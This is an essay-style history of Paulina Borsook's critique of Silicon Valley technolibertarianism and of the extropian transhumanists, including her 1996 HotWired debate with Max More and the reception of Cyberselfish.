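# Paulina Borsook on the extropians and transhumanism: Cyberselfish and the culture that early AI-risk thinking came from

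## Borsook, Silicon Valley libertarianism and the extropians up to 1996

Paulina Borsook is an American writer who has worked in and around the Californian computer industry since the early 1980s and became an early critic of its politics. She is best known for *Cyberselfish*, a book on the libertarian culture of Silicon Valley that came out in 2000 and returned to print in September 2026. The extropians, one of the groups she wrote about, gathered from 1988 around the philosopher Max More, first in Los Angeles and then on an Internet mailing list. They were transhumanists, who believed that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. Most of them also wanted as little government as possible. Some people who later warned that advanced AI could end in catastrophe, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, had first moved in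 extropian circles, so Borsook's description of that culture is relevant to the origins of AI-risk thinking.

### From Pasadena to Wired

Borsook grew up in Pasadena, where her classmates' fathers worked at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In *Cyber selfish*, Borsook (1996) remembered the fathers as good liberals who voted for the party of the New Deal. They knew that the government had spent heavily on science after Sputnik and had helped pay for their own education. They concluded that society, acting through government, owed something to everyone in it.

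Borsook's start in the industry was happy. In *Cyberselfish*, the printed text of a lecture she gave at Yale in September 2000, Borsook (2001) recalled that at her first software company, in 1981, she could set her own hours and wear jeans, and the president did his own typing. She moved to a computer magazine in 1983, attended the first commercial conference on the Internet in 1987, and joined the masthead of the new magazine Wired in 1993 as, in her words, its token feminist, humanist and sceptic. At first she thought the engineers she met were the same sort of people as her parents' friends. In an interview with heise, *The religion of technolibertarianism*, she described noticing moments when they were not, and filing each one away as another case of "that" before she understood what "that" was.

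### The argument of "Cyberselfish"

She gave her answer in "Cyberselfish", an essay in the July/August 1996 issue of Mother Jones. The British magazine Prospect ran a shorter version in November. The following April, Andresen (1997) copied the whole essay to a Norwegian discussion list in *Janne Bromseth i Universitetsavisa om nettet og kjønnsroller*, because he thought Borsook had described the American net libertarian better than he could.

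The essay opens by contrasting the Pasadena fathers with the younger technologists of Silicon Valley. The technologists were liberal about abortion, drugs and domestic partners, but Borsook found them "violently lacking in compassion, ravingly anti-government" and opposed to almost any kind of regulation. She then traces their prosperity to government support. The government had funded the Internet until recently. Early computers grew out of government-funded electronics research, and without those computers there would have been no microprocessor industry. Stanford, Berkeley, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, which trained the industry's workers, relied on public grants and tax-favoured partnerships with business.

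Borsook also disputes the high-tech libertarians' belief that the private sector could do everything. She argues that basic research cannot pass a short-term market test, and that software entrepreneurs could not profit from intellectual property unless a government enforced the rights to it. She compares these libertarians to the spoiled teenage children of successful immigrants, who take the new country's comforts for granted and resent its rules.

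Borsook thinks clever people miss this because government does much of its good out of sight. Her example is a week she spent at a rich acquaintance's house at Lake Tahoe. He complained that the building code would not let him change the outline of his chalet. She pointed out that in Los Angeles, which until recently had no such code, the rich built houses that blocked their neighbours' views, and he looked puzzled. He had driven there on an interstate highway, his toddlers drank the tap water, and environmental rules had kept the lake blue.

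The last part of the essay is about power. People with new money expect a hearing on public questions, and Borsook feared that these ones knew little history or political science and were not much good with other people. She lists the costs she expected:

- They would guard their privacy against the state and ignore the companies selling their data.
- They would give little to charity.
- They would move toxic manufacturing to places with weaker rules.
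- They would neglect cities.

Borsook warns that within 20 or 30 years the country might lose the industry that public investment had built. She ends by comparing technolibertarians to the timber, cattle and mining barons of the nineteenth century, who also made private fortunes from public resources.

The history of public funding is the strongest part of the essay. Most of the rest relies on parties, friends and online quarrels, and Borsook gives no figure or source for her claim that high-tech workers ranked among the lowest for charitable giving. She also assumes that people who have benefited from a public programme are obliged to support such programmes, which a libertarian would reject. Her own Yale lecture includes a case that doesn't fit her argument. T.J. Rodgers, the chief executive of Cypress Semiconductor and her candidate for "Mr. Technolibertarian", had organised petitions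 asking business leaders to renounce corporate welfare, so he was not asking to keep the subsidy while abolishing the state. As heise noted, "The Californian Ideology", by Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, had already made the case about state funding, to which Borsook added the people and the anecdotes. The essay does not mention the extropians.

### What she meant by technolibertarianism

In her talk at Yale, Borsook defined her main term, technolibertarianism, more carefully than she had before. She used it for the anti-government, pro-market mindset common in high tech, whether or not the people who hold it call themselves libertarians. She admitted to using "libertarian" in a "weasel-word, screwy way". She did not mean the Libertarian Party, and she had no interest in the quarrels between libertarians and followers of the novelist Ayn Rand. A technolibertarian might be a registered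 Republican or Democrat, or might not care about elections.

She called this outlook a religion, in the sense of "a set of mostly unconscious, commonly held, collective beliefs". To an anthropologist from Mars, she argued, a married Eastern Orthodox priest and a lesbian Episcopalian lay worker would look much alike despite their many disagreements, because both had inherited the same tradition. She thought technical people inherited libertarianism in the same way, and that some were fanatics while others were merely observant. She told heise that libertarianism was therefore a poor guide to how anyone would vote, and noted that both American parties had raised plenty of money in the 2000 presidential election.

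This definition is hard to test, because if the belief is mostly unconscious and does not show in how people vote, surveys and election results are weak evidence against it. The best outside support Borsook offered was a phone call to J. A. English-Lueck, an anthropologist at San Jose State whose team was conducting a years-long study of Silicon Valley. When Borsook described what she had been seeing, English-Lueck answered, "We see that all the time!" This gives her account some support, but it is Borsook's report of a conversation, not a finding from the fieldwork.

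Two of the groups that openly held a version of the creed overlapped with the extropians. One followed bionomics, the doctrine that an economy works like an ecosystem and can be left to regulate itself, which Michael Rothschild set out in a 1990 book of that name. The other, the cypherpunks, promoted strong encryption to protect people from state power and, according to the libertarian magazine Reason, opposed any government restriction on cryptography. The contents list in Reboil's *Extropy* includes a review of Rothschild's book in the ninth issue of the extropians' magazine and an article by Hal Finney on privacy and electronic cash in the tenth.

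### How the extropians formed

Max More was born Max O'Connor and grew up in Bristol, England. He studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford in the 1980s. While there, he became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American cryonics company that freezes people after legal death in the hope of reviving them later. He then went to the University of Southern California for a doctorate in philosophy, and there he met another graduate student, Tom W. Bell, who wrote under the name T.0. Morrow.

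Bell coined the word "extropy". Morrow (1996), in *Original inspiration for 'extropy'?*, dated it to 10 and 11 January 1988, when he was playing with physics equations in his journal, replacing grams with bits of information. Since density is grams per cubic metre, he wondered whether resolution might be bits per cubic metre. He eventually reached entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder, and reversed the idea. Extropy became the group's metaphor for growth in intelligence, order, vitality and the capacity to improve, though nobody could measure it.

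The two men published the first issue of Extropy magazine in August/September 1988. Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, put the print run at 50 copies. According to Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism*, the editors named libertarian politics in that issue as one of the subjects they would promote. By the fifth issue they were printing pieces called "Deep Anarchy" and "Our Enemy, 'The State'". The mailing list opened in 1991, and the Extropy Institute followed in 1992. More (1997), in *Extropy Institute*, described the institute as a tax-exempt educational corporation.

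The Institute held its first conference, Extro 1, in Sunnyvale in 1994. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the keynote, on how robots would inevitably supersede human beings, and Eric Drexler, the leading theorist of nanotechnology, also spoke. The journalist Ed Regis attended and profiled the group for Wired in "Meet the Extropians". More told him that the new surname stood for his goal, "always to improve, never to be static", and Hughes credits the profile with making the group far more visible. In a post to the list, More (1996) counted more than 400 e-mails from readers of the article, nearly all of them curious or enthusiastic. People who dislike a group seldom write to its president, so these e-mails are weak evidence of what Wired's readers thought. Still, Wired, which listed Borsook on its masthead, had given the extropians their biggest audience so far.

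Moravec's theme caused some dispute on the list. Goertzel reports that when the critic Mark Dery asked Moravec in 1993 what his robots would mean for society, Moravec answered that it hardly mattered what people did, because they would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". In August 1996 a list member, Lyle Burkhead, asked what extropians should do about someone who meant to set such forces going. More replied that Moravec was not plotting to kill anybody. As More read it, people would eventually have to choose between becoming posthuman, or no longer human in the present sense, and risking dying out. He thought Moravec's forecast was wrong in any case. He wanted to encourage more people to keep upgrading themselves, so that "the odds of the nasty possibilities are minimized". The extropians were therefore already discussing machines that might replace humanity, but More proposed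 no limit on those machines.

### The Principles and spontaneous order

More kept a statement of shared beliefs and revised it often. In July 1996 he posted version 2.6 to the list as More (1996), in *The Extropian Principles*. It had five headings:

- **Boundless Expansion:** seek more intelligence, an unlimited lifespan and the removal of political, cultural, biological and psychological limits, and spread into the universe.
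- **Self-Transformation:** improve yourself morally, mentally and physically, through reason and experiment.
- **Dynamic Optimism:** act on positive expectations, and avoid both blind faith and pessimism.
- **Intelligent Technology:** use science and technology to get past limits that biology, culture and environment impose.
- **Spontaneous Order:** support decentralised, voluntary ways of coordinating people.

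The fifth principle, spontaneous order, contained most of the politics. An order is spontaneous when many parts, each following its own rules, produce a pattern that nobody designed. More's examples included biological evolution, ecosystems, the brain and computer systems that allocate processing power through something like a market. His social example was the free market, and Hughes traces his argument for it to the economist Friedrich Hayek and to Rand. More argued that no group of experts can know enough to run an economy, and that prices gather the scattered knowledge the experts lack. Central control therefore does worse than the market, and it also stifles the experiment and dissent on which progress depends. He concluded that society was evolving away from "tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" towards power shared among autonomous agents, though few of the people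 in Borsook's essay would have included democracy in that list.

A member called Hal objected that if spontaneous order means whatever happens without a designer, governments seem to be spontaneous orders too. More (1996), in *Re*, a post of 11 August, answered that governments might result from such a process without being examples of it. Private property rights and price signals order a market, and he could not see an equivalent in the history of states. This leaves the question of who upholds the property rights. Borsook and the extropians really disagreed about that, and the examples from evolution and the brain do not settle it. Borsook's answer in "Cyberselfish" was the government. Bell had given the extropian answer in 1991, in an article on "Privately Produced Law" that drew on David Friedman's scheme for a society without a state.

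Eight days later, in another post headed *Re*, More (1996) told the list that he was dropping Spontaneous Order as a principle. He wrote that most people did not understand it and that it might suggest extropians liked every spontaneous order and all its results. He planned to replace it with Self-Ownership, which is no less libertarian.

Goertzel wrote that the vast majority of extropians wanted to abolish government totally or nearly so. The only count, a 2002 poll of the list cited by Hughes, found a smaller majority, with 56 per cent choosing "libertarian" or "anarchist/self-governance".

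### A Sunday in Culver City

For *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story in the British newspaper the Observer, McClellan (1995) joined a handful of extropians one Sunday in a flat in Culver City, Los Angeles. They had met because the Institute was struggling. It had about 360 paid-up members, and another 500 people followed the mailing list. They discussed a book, courses in future studies and a cable news programme that would report scientific advances instead of disasters. A man who called himself Jay Prime Positive tried to finish the extropian handshake with a leap towards the stars, but the ceiling was too low. He also talked about the several bodies he would like to have after uploading, the proposed transfer of a human mind into a computer.

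Some members worked in the industry Borsook was writing about. Romana Machado worked at Apple on the Newton, a hand-held computer, and had released a free program for hiding encrypted messages. She shared a house in Sunnyvale with two other extropians to increase one another's productivity. Regina Pancake, who made props for science-fiction films and television, had come to the group through cryonics after a car crash.

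More told McClellan that people polluted the air and the oceans because nobody owned them, and that private owners would use them more sensibly. Borsook, who had grown up with Los Angeles smog, instead credited regulation with reducing it, citing in her essay the ban on burning rubbish, the controls on refineries and the smog devices that federal rules required on cars. They also differed over the regulation of medicine. Borsook praised the Food and Drug Administration for the purity of the chemicals in her neighbours' laboratories, while More's Principles promised vigorous resistance to any state that imposed its own judgement of what was safe for people experimenting on themselves.

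McClellan thought More was calm and disarmingly reasonable, and he did not think the group could be dismissed as cranks, because scientists in respectable American laboratories were discussing the same ideas. More insisted that extropians were not elitists and that the benefits of the future they imagined would eventually trickle down to everyone. In 1996 Borsook directly accused More of elitism in a debate on Wired's website.

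## The 1996 debate between Borsook and Max More on becoming posthuman

Late on 11 August 1996, More told the extropians' mailing list that he was debating Borsook about becoming posthuman on HotWired, the online offshoot of Wired. The debate was planned to have eight parts and ran in HotWired's Brain Tennis forum, where two opponents posted in turn. In *Posthumanity debate on HotWired*, More (1996) described Borsook as an "anti-transhumanist". When he told the list about the debate, he had written a 450-word opening statement, she had replied, and he had just finished his second post.

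More thanked nine people for editing his posts, above all Greg Burch. The others were Robin Hanson, later well known as an economist; Anders Sandberg, who founded the Swedish transhumanist group Aleph; More's wife Natasha; Bell, under his pen name Morrow; and the list members Peter Voss, Reilly Jones, Sasha Chislenko and Eric Forste. More also urged everyone on the list to join in "on the transhumanist side" in Threads, HotWired's section for reader comments.

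On 15 August, More (1996), in *HotWired posthuman debate*, relayed an associate producer's report that the debate had drawn more comments than any earlier one at the same stage. Five days later he counted 90 comments, a record. These numbers are weak evidence of public interest, because More had sent his own members there, and he praised two of them, Chislenko and David Musick, for their comments. He also mentioned HotWired's 400,000 registered subscribers, but that figure covered the whole site.

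Some of the comments were hostile. Mark Stahlman, who More believed worked for the New York firm New Media Associates, called him "dishonest" and a "madman". In *Mark Stahlman, entropian*, More (1996) called the post vicious but also asked the list for Stahlman's writings in case the two could have a productive discussion. Other readers called the extropians a cult, which More found frustrating.

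Musick told opponents that they could keep their limitations if they wished, but that "ultimately, they will cost you your existence". Another list member, Douglas Houts, objected that this sounded threatening and would put off people who might otherwise change their minds. Max More agreed with Houts about the wording, but his complaint was about tactics, since he added that he understood and appreciated what Musick was saying.

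HotWired asked Borsook and More to continue their debate aloud for half an hour and planned to release the recording through RealAudio, an early system for playing sound over the Internet. More later gave the time of a live discussion as 11 a.m. Pacific time on Friday 23 August, but it is unclear whether it took place. No transcript of the written debate appears to survive online. The main record of Borsook's side is one sentence in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002), which says that she took More to task "for selfishness, elitism and escapism".

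Selfishness fits the title of the essay she had just published in Mother Jones. But Hughes was a transhumanist who wanted a more democratic movement, and he called the extropians elitist himself, so he may have grouped her arguments into his own categories. He also got at least one date wrong, placing Mark Dery's book *Escape Velocity* in 1997, although people were discussing it on the extropians' list before the debate began. His summary is a reasonable guide to Borsook's subjects, but it leaves out her reasoning.

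### More's case for becoming posthuman

More made his fullest case in *FROM HUMAN TO POSTHUMAN*, an essay he wrote for the German online magazine Telepolis and did not address to Borsook. He asked first whether posthumans were possible and then whether anyone should want to become one.

He defined posthumans physically as people who have changed their genes, bodies and brains so deeply that it no longer makes sense to class them as *Homo sapiens*. Psychologically, he thought they might have different motives from ours, or at least be able to change their motives, for instance by controlling their moods or sexual desires.

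To show that this was possible, More started with what medicine could already do. People took Prozac and wore pacemakers, and researchers were making artificial retinas. He expected engineered viruses that could alter the genes of any cell in an adult body, and then nanotechnology that could build anything atom by atom and end ageing and most involuntary death. Uploading might follow, and could let a mind run a million times faster. His evidence is much weaker for the later steps, since the success of pacemakers gives little reason to think that a computer could hold a person's mind.

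More thought people should want all this because ageing weakens them just as they begin to gather wisdom, and because evolution has limited their creativity and attention. He regarded the objection that death gives life its meaning as a rationalisation of something nobody could avoid. He thought meaning came from continually outgrowing one's old forms, and that an endless life would allow more of this.

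More also answered the objection that enhancement is unnatural. He argued that doctors already interfere with nature when they prescribe psychiatric drugs or operate on hearts, and that nature itself keeps producing more complex forms, so overcoming limits is natural. But ageing is natural too, and so is the wish to accept it, so calling something natural doesn't settle which to choose. More acknowledged that people should "step carefully" when changing their brains and genes, but he named nobody to check that they did, a job Borsook would have given to the government.

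### Selfishness

Borsook could call this project selfish only if people owe others more than to leave them alone. In her essay, she had argued that technologists owed something to the public that had paid for their industry. Anyone who accepts such an obligation will ask what a person seeking an endless life plans to do for everyone else, but a libertarian who thinks people owe only what they have agreed to will think that person has nothing to justify.

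More's closest reply to Borsook is a paper for the 1997 Ars Electronica festival in Austria, though he did not address it to her either. In *Beyond the Machine*, More (1997) argued that humans consist of mechanical parts but have properties, such as free choice, that the parts lack. He thought this freedom was incomplete, because smokers and compulsive eaters cannot stop, and nobody can simply choose what sort of person to be. His example was the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion. Many nerve pathways run from it to the cortex, which handles reasoning, but few run the other way, so a feeling is hard to shut off once it starts. More proposed adding pathways "from emotional to cognitive centers", although the shortage he had just described was in the other direction. He expected people to become more aware of their emotions and able to change them. They would then have more responsibility,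 because they could blame less on their genes, parents or hormones.

More ended by affirming a determination "to treat other humans as ends in themselves", which rules out using people. He also warned that others might use the same technologies to create "happy slaves". But the responsibility he describes is mostly for one's own life. A person could fully meet it without ever helping anyone, which is roughly what Borsook complained about.

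Max More went further in 2000, when he revised the Extropian Principles. "The demand for freedom without responsibility is an adolescent's demand for license," he wrote in his commentary. Hughes read the commentary as a break with Rand's enlightened selfishness and an argument for the rule of law and civic responsibility. He inferred that More was responding partly to critics and to less libertarian transhumanists, especially in Europe, but did not credit Borsook in particular.

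### Elitism

Elitism might mean wanting to rule other people, which Stahlman accused the extropians of. More replied that this was obviously false, and their hostility to central control supports him. Elitism might also mean that they did not much care what happened to people who could not keep up. That charge is harder to answer, but it holds only if enhancement will reach some people long before others and those who wait will suffer for it.

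More had told the Observer in 1995 that the benefits would trickle down, though Goertzel noticed that extropians wrote little about how that would happen. More's answer works only if the people at the bottom survive long enough to benefit, and Musick's comment in August 1996 suggested that they might not. Hughes drew the same conclusion about the Singularity, the predicted point at which AI exceeds human intelligence and change becomes hard to foresee. He wrote that it would raise up a technically skilled elite "while most likely wiping out everybody else", and that an extropian's best insurance was to work individually on becoming posthuman. But in his own posts that August, More wanted as many people as possible to upgrade themselves.

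Other critics, including Dery, found elitism in the wider circle around *Wired*. He quoted Stewart Brand, the founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, as saying that "elites basically drive civilization", and attacked a "creepily elitist Dictatorship of the Nerdoisie". He worried about the gap between rich technologists and people in minimum-wage service jobs, and about companies that answered to nobody. Borsook made a similar complaint about Silicon Valley, but Dery was writing there about the futurologists whom *Wired* admired and did not name the extropians.

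### Escapism

A critic who calls transhumanists escapist has to show that hopes of uploading, space travel and endless life distract people from problems they could work on now. The charge is stronger if the hopes are also unrealistic. Dery called posthumanism "an altogether science-fictional notion (at least for the moment)", but admitted that the dream of leaving the body behind appealed to almost everyone.

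More had already answered part of this in 1995, when he told McClellan that extropians had to care about the environment because they planned to come back to Earth. He gave a fuller answer in July 2000, in reply to Erik Davis, whose column in the online magazine Feed had described the extropians' "almost adolescent hatred of limitations". Feed held the reply for four months and cut most of it, so More posted the whole text to the list. In *Full text of my response to Erik Davis from Feedmag*, More (2000) asked whether Davis thought it was a mistake to oppose ageing, depression and uncontrollable rage. He denied that extropians expected a paradise or an end to all conflict, and said they wanted continual improvement. He conceded that until recently they had "emphasized the positive possibilities more than the potential dangers", because, he said, the world already had plenty of doomsayers.

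More's best point is that ageing and depression are problems now, so someone trying to cure them is not running away from the present. This defends the medical part of the programme much better than it defends uploading. The tone of his Telepolis essay also makes the charge of escapism easier to believe, since he ended it by calling on readers to "blast out of our old forms, our ignorance, our weakness, and our mortality". Whether extropians neglected nearer problems depends on how they spent their time and money, and More gave Davis no evidence about that.

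### Dery, Moravec and the rest of the group

Moravec was much blunter than More about the people who would be left behind. In the 1993 exchange with Dery that Goertzel quotes, Moravec called the social and economic implications of his robots "largely irrelevant". He said that unhappy lives and horrible deaths had always been part of the history of life, and that "what really matters in the long run is what's left over". He asked whether it mattered to anyone now that the dinosaurs were extinct. When Dery said he would not compare failed reptiles to people on the lowest rungs of society, Moravec replied that he would.

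Goertzel had described the exchange to the extropians' list on 2 August 1996, before the Borsook debate, having just taught *Escape Velocity* in a course at Rutgers University. In his summary, Moravec thought that humans were becoming obsolete, so "a few billion more or less doesn't make much difference". Those are Goertzel's words, harsher than the ones he later quoted from Moravec.

Moravec may not have meant all of it. Goertzel thought Moravec was playing devil's advocate, and Moravec (1993) was milder in *The Age of Robots*, where he wrote that humanity would have produced "a worthy successor" or turned itself into something new, depending on one's point of view. But his later book *Robot* is grim in places. In January 2001 a list member, Jim Fehlinger, copied out passages he found disquieting, in which former humans live in space without mandatory laws and eat neighbours that fall behind.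 Moravec wrote that this "may be routine for humans who dally too long on slow Earth". That is a forecast, and someone can predict that people will lose out while thinking it a disaster. His comments to Dery were worse because he was saying that people's fate did not matter.

It is unclear how far the extropians shared this view. Hughes called Moravec an "Extropian Board member", which would tie him closely to the group, but Goertzel, Hughes's source for the quotation, called him only "an Extropian stalwart and hero". The extropians chose him as keynote speaker in 1994, but that was before Dery's book came out.

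More's own tests of membership do not settle the question. He told Davis that extropians were people who assented to the Principles, but when he posted them in July 1996, he had said only that extropians shared these attitudes "to various degrees". Members were still arguing about who counted as an extropian in June 2000, when *Extropian, extropian, and line-drawing* (More, 2000) quoted Brian Atkins's view that the Principles provided the line the group needed. None of the five headings in the 1996 version commits anyone to Moravec's indifference.

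The members also didn't agree that anyone could speak for them. When Chris Hind described More as a "central authority", Whitaker (1996), who agreed with almost everything More said, objected that this made it sound as if everyone would follow him. They also disagreed about robots. That November, Lyle Burkhead argued that intelligent machines would let people accomplish more with less work, and Musick (1996), in *Transforming Ourselves*, replied that Burkhead had not thought far enough ahead. Somebody in the thread predicted that humans would look worse to such machines than murderous psychopaths look to us, because humans waste so much energy and matter. A member who signed himself Max M, apparently not More, didn't believe the machines would see humans that way.

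So it would be unfair to attribute Moravec's answer to every extropian. More's reply to Burkhead that August is better evidence of what the group's founder thought. But his remedy was to get more people to upgrade themselves, which would not help people who could not afford to or did not want to.

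## What Cyberselfish says about the extropians, and how readers judged it

Borsook published *Cyberselfish* in 2000, four years after her debate with More, and it is unclear whether the book mentions the extropians. Hughes listed it right after the debate in his account of the extropians' critics, as if it continued the quarrel, but he quoted nothing from it. The first edition's jacket mentions ravers, cypherpunks, anarcho-capitalists and "gilders", Borsook's name for admirers of the technology writer George Gilder. Her own list of the book's subjects does not include More, transhumanism, cryonics or uploading. Neither does the long opening passage reprinted by Mars Hill Audio, a Christian audio magazine. One of the chapters might still discuss the extropians, but only the full text or its index would settle that. Without such a passage, it would be wrong to attribute any view of them to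 the book.

### How Borsook made the book

Borsook first offered the idea for *Cyberselfish* to New York publishers in 1994. One editor told her that cars contributed more to the economy than high tech did, and that nobody published books on the culture of Detroit car workers. She began work on the book in 1996. According to Salon, whose reviewer had been an editor at Wired, the book was first going to be published by HardWired, the book imprint of Wired's parent company. She fell out with Wired and took the book to Broadway Books, then fell out with Broadway too. A German bookseller's listing still shows the Broadway version, with the subtitle "How the Digital Elite Is Undermining Our Society, Culture, and Values". In *Paulina Borsook* (Castellani, Martin and Brown, 2000), a discussion on the online community the WELL, she said that PublicAffairs had bought the book in April 1999.

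Borsook described how she planned the book in a continuation of that discussion (Lebkowsky, Borsook and Martin, 2000). She knew she needed chapters on bionomics, the fight over encryption, Wired, philanthropy in high tech and how the culture arose. She floundered for six months. Then she read a personal ad in a Santa Cruz newspaper, and the structure came to her as she drove home from the bank. She estimated that the published text was about the thirteenth draft.

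Cyberselfish is a series of portraits. Borsook went to the bionomics conferences, examined Wired's first five years and spent time with the cypherpunks. She asked why rich technologists gave so little away, looked for the origins of their politics and ended with some thoughts on what to do. Publishers Weekly highlighted her "technolumpen", freelancers who rarely got medical or retirement benefits from the companies they worked for.

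Borsook called the book "gonzo anthropology of a subculture" and admitted that it could not pass as journalism, because much of it rested on anecdote and experience. She also said that she almost always talked to ten people where most writers would have talked to one. Her sketches are decent evidence that the people she describes existed, but much weaker evidence of how common they were, because she did not choose whom to talk to systematically.

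### What might connect the extropians to it

Borsook divided technolibertarianism into a political and a philosophical form, and compared the first to the milder kind of plague and the second to the deadlier kind. In the passages Salon quotes, she describes the political form as mostly "convenient obliviousness" to the need for government, and the philosophical form as a "psychologically brittle, prepolitical autism" with "a discomfort with the core of what many consider to be human".

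Borsook used that last phrase to describe people who liked being in sole command of a computer and resented the demands of living with others. Applying it to the extropians because they hoped to leave the human body behind is an inference, and the phrase does not fit them especially well. They shared houses and held meetings and conferences, and More wanted people to understand their emotions better.

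Her chapter on the cypherpunks comes closer, because that group overlapped with the extropians. In a passage that Salon quotes, she wrote that the cypherpunks saw everyone in government as stupid, crooked or hungry for power, the way an angry adolescent sees his parents. But she told Castellani and colleagues that the same chapter defended much of the cypherpunks' cause and condemned the government's behaviour over encryption. So even if she had meant the extropians as well, her verdict on this part of their politics would have been mixed.

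In January 2001, a reviewer of Steven Levy's book *Crypto* wrote in the New York Times Book Review that the extropians stood at "the farthest fringes" of the encryption movement and expected the nation-state to collapse. Hal Finney looked in Levy's index and found no extropians there. The reviewer had apparently supplied the connection himself, and a reader who knows about the 1996 debate could easily read a connection into *Cyberselfish* in the same way.

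Bionomics is the other possible link. Borsook said she meant the chapter to cover "pseudo-biological thinking" in general as well as Rothschild's book, and More had used evolution and ecosystems to argue for free markets. But Salon pointed out that people also use biological metaphors for other purposes. Jane Jacobs's *The Nature of Economies*, probably the best-known book of this kind at the time, was mainly about ethics. More's use of such comparisons therefore does not show that he was making excuses for an economy that left people behind.

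### Whether "technolibertarian" is too loose to be wrong

Borsook's label, technolibertarian, easily fits the extropians of the early 1990s. In her opening pages, she described technolibertarianism as ranging from eighteenth-century liberalism to "anarcho-capitalism, and beyond", and allowed that a person might hold it after careful thought or simply because his colleagues did. The extropians, whose magazine printed "Our Enemy, 'The State'", belong at the anarchist end, and More had certainly thought about his position. Goertzel, who knew the extropians well, suggested a similar label in a passage that Hughes quotes, writing that "one might call it libertarian transhumanism".

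The fit later became less exact. In *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0*, More (1998) defined extropians simply as "those who seek to increase extropy" and wrote of an "open society", a phrase many social democrats would accept. Natasha Vita-More, a prominent extropian and Max More's wife, said that members' politics varied. Leaders who want a movement to grow have a reason to say this, and a milder statement of principles does not show that anyone's views had changed. But although an extropian was likely to be a libertarian, the 2002 poll of the mailing list partly supports her, since more than two in five did not choose a libertarian or anarchist label.

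A more general problem with the label is that Borsook took both denial and hostility as evidence for it, so nothing her subjects said in reply could prove her wrong. She wrote that she had lost count of the "thoughtful, sweet" technologists who denied being libertarians and then said something libertarian about stupid government or the discipline of the market. That inference is reasonable, since people do hold views whose names they dislike. But she also treated hostility as confirmation. She told Castellani and colleagues that the people attacking her online were like "plants in the audience", and she told Bailey, in the Independent profile *Paulina Borsook*, "For every mean remark I want to say, 'Thank you'".

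The label survives this, in my judgement of the evidence, only because she also named people it did not fit.

Borsook thought technolibertarianism was less common around Boston, found Microsoft too "feudal" for it, and had occasionally met liberal programmers. The term doesn't fit a technologist who favours regulation and public spending, but it describes little beyond a person's views on government. Pountain (2000) opened his review in Political Quarterly by asking what Silicon Valley's entrepreneurs have in common with Montana's survivalist militias. His answer was that both claim to want an end to all government, though the two groups share little else. Applied to the extropians, the label leaves out life extension, uploading and intelligent machines, which set them apart from other libertarians.

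Libertarians had a different complaint, that Borsook did not understand spontaneous order. Reason made this argument in 2000 and repeated it in *The Cyberselfish Revival Shows Libertarianism Continues To Be Misunderstood* (2025). Borsook had written that libertarianism appeals to engineers because they like to fix things and get them right. Reason's reviewer answered that an engineer looks for the single best design, and that Hayek blamed this habit of mind for socialism and central planning.

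That is a fair account of Hayek, but Borsook's claim was about what engineers find attractive, and people can be attracted to ideas that conflict. The extropians, for example, did not want anyone to design the economy but were eager to redesign their own bodies and brains. Max More also knew Hayek's argument about prices and could defend it, so he does not fit Borsook's usual picture of an unreflective believer.

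Reason also said that she never mentioned drug laws. Borsook told the WELL that her last chapter covered where she agreed with libertarians, including on free speech, pornography and the drug wars. The two accounts can hardly both be right, but she did call herself a "fierce civil libertarian" in Christianity Today's *Silicon Values* (2001). She disagreed with libertarians mainly about markets and public services.

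### The reviews of 2000

Salon's reviewer felt "trapped in late 1996" while reading Cyberselfish. By 2000, he wrote, the Internet's heroes were people like Jeff Bezos of Amazon, and some were inviting the government to regulate their industries. Few of the new arrivals had heard of Phil Zimmermann, who had faced prison for distributing encryption software. Wired had new owners and women in its top editorial jobs, and it was publishing essays that questioned technological progress. The reviewer had left Wired five months earlier and said this coloured his reaction to Borsook's chapter on the magazine, but the changes he listed were real.

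Borsook's Yale lecture that September contains a reply of sorts. She agreed that many business people had entered the industry and that it was no longer an outsider. However, she said, "regimes change, but culture perseveres", and the newcomers had kept the old talk of freedom and revolution. That would explain why a portrait of 1996 might still be useful in 2000. It does not excuse her neglect of the later Wired, where she could have checked whether the culture had persevered.

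Salon's reviewer, who was 32, also doubted that the beliefs would last. He thought libertarianism was a phase young people went through after getting rich overnight, and he expected his friends to care more about the local primary school once they had children. Like Borsook, he was generalizing from his own friends.

The complaint about geography is harder to answer. Salon thought that by "high tech" Borsook meant people in the San Francisco Bay Area who had been active in online forums between 1993 and 1998. Grossman, in *Bullied nerds exact financial revenge*, found that she never quite proved her case beyond the western corridor from San Jose to Seattle. Pountain had worked in the computer industry for nearly 20 years and thought of it as almost part of the public sector, so her account surprised him. The complaint matters less for the book's account of the extropians, who were centred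 on California, than for its use as a guide to technologists in general.

Some readers disputed her accuracy. The writer R. U. Sirius, who said he had been ranting about right-wing technolibertarians since at least 1993, said on the WELL that she had badly mischaracterised an event he took part in and a friend's role in the culture. He gave no details, and he had mislaid the book before finishing it. Borsook replied that the rest of the book would have answered his objections about civil liberties, but she did not address the alleged errors.

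*Cyberjealous*, a satire published in Mises Daily by the Mises Institute, a libertarian think tank, ranked the book with *Uncle Tom's Cabin* and mocked Borsook's concern for "the ones who weren't able to cash out". The title implies that she envied the rich, but even if she did, that has no bearing on whether the government had paid for the Internet or whether technologists gave too little to charity.

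Her manner put off some readers who agreed with her. Salon, which praised her caricatures and found the cypherpunk chapter hilarious, noted that she kept calling the cypherpunks adolescent and conceded at least three times that Wired had changed. Borsook recalled receiving two reviews on the same day: the Seattle Weekly liked her style but thought her half wrong, while the San Francisco Chronicle thought her mostly right but compared her to an obnoxious guest who ought to shut up. The Austin Chronicle's *Technically Speaking* (2000) suggested "cybercynical" as a better title. The Christian Science Monitor's *The cyberfuture may not compute* was warmer and called the book "savvy". PublicAffairs issued an updated paperback the next year, and according to LoveReading it had a new afterword in which Borsook answered the jeers.

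### The return of the book

The book sold poorly and Borsook stopped getting work. Interest in it revived after Gil Durán, a journalist who writes the newsletter The Nerd Reich, found her name in David Golumbia's *Cyberlibertarianism*, read *Cyberselfish* and wrote a thread about her on Bluesky in 2025. In The Nerd Reich's *Great News*, he said that the thread led to a New York Times profile and that she had a new book deal within a few months. Tin House published the new edition, a 336-page paperback, on 15 September 2026. Mother Jones profiled Borsook that summer, and WIRED did so in September.

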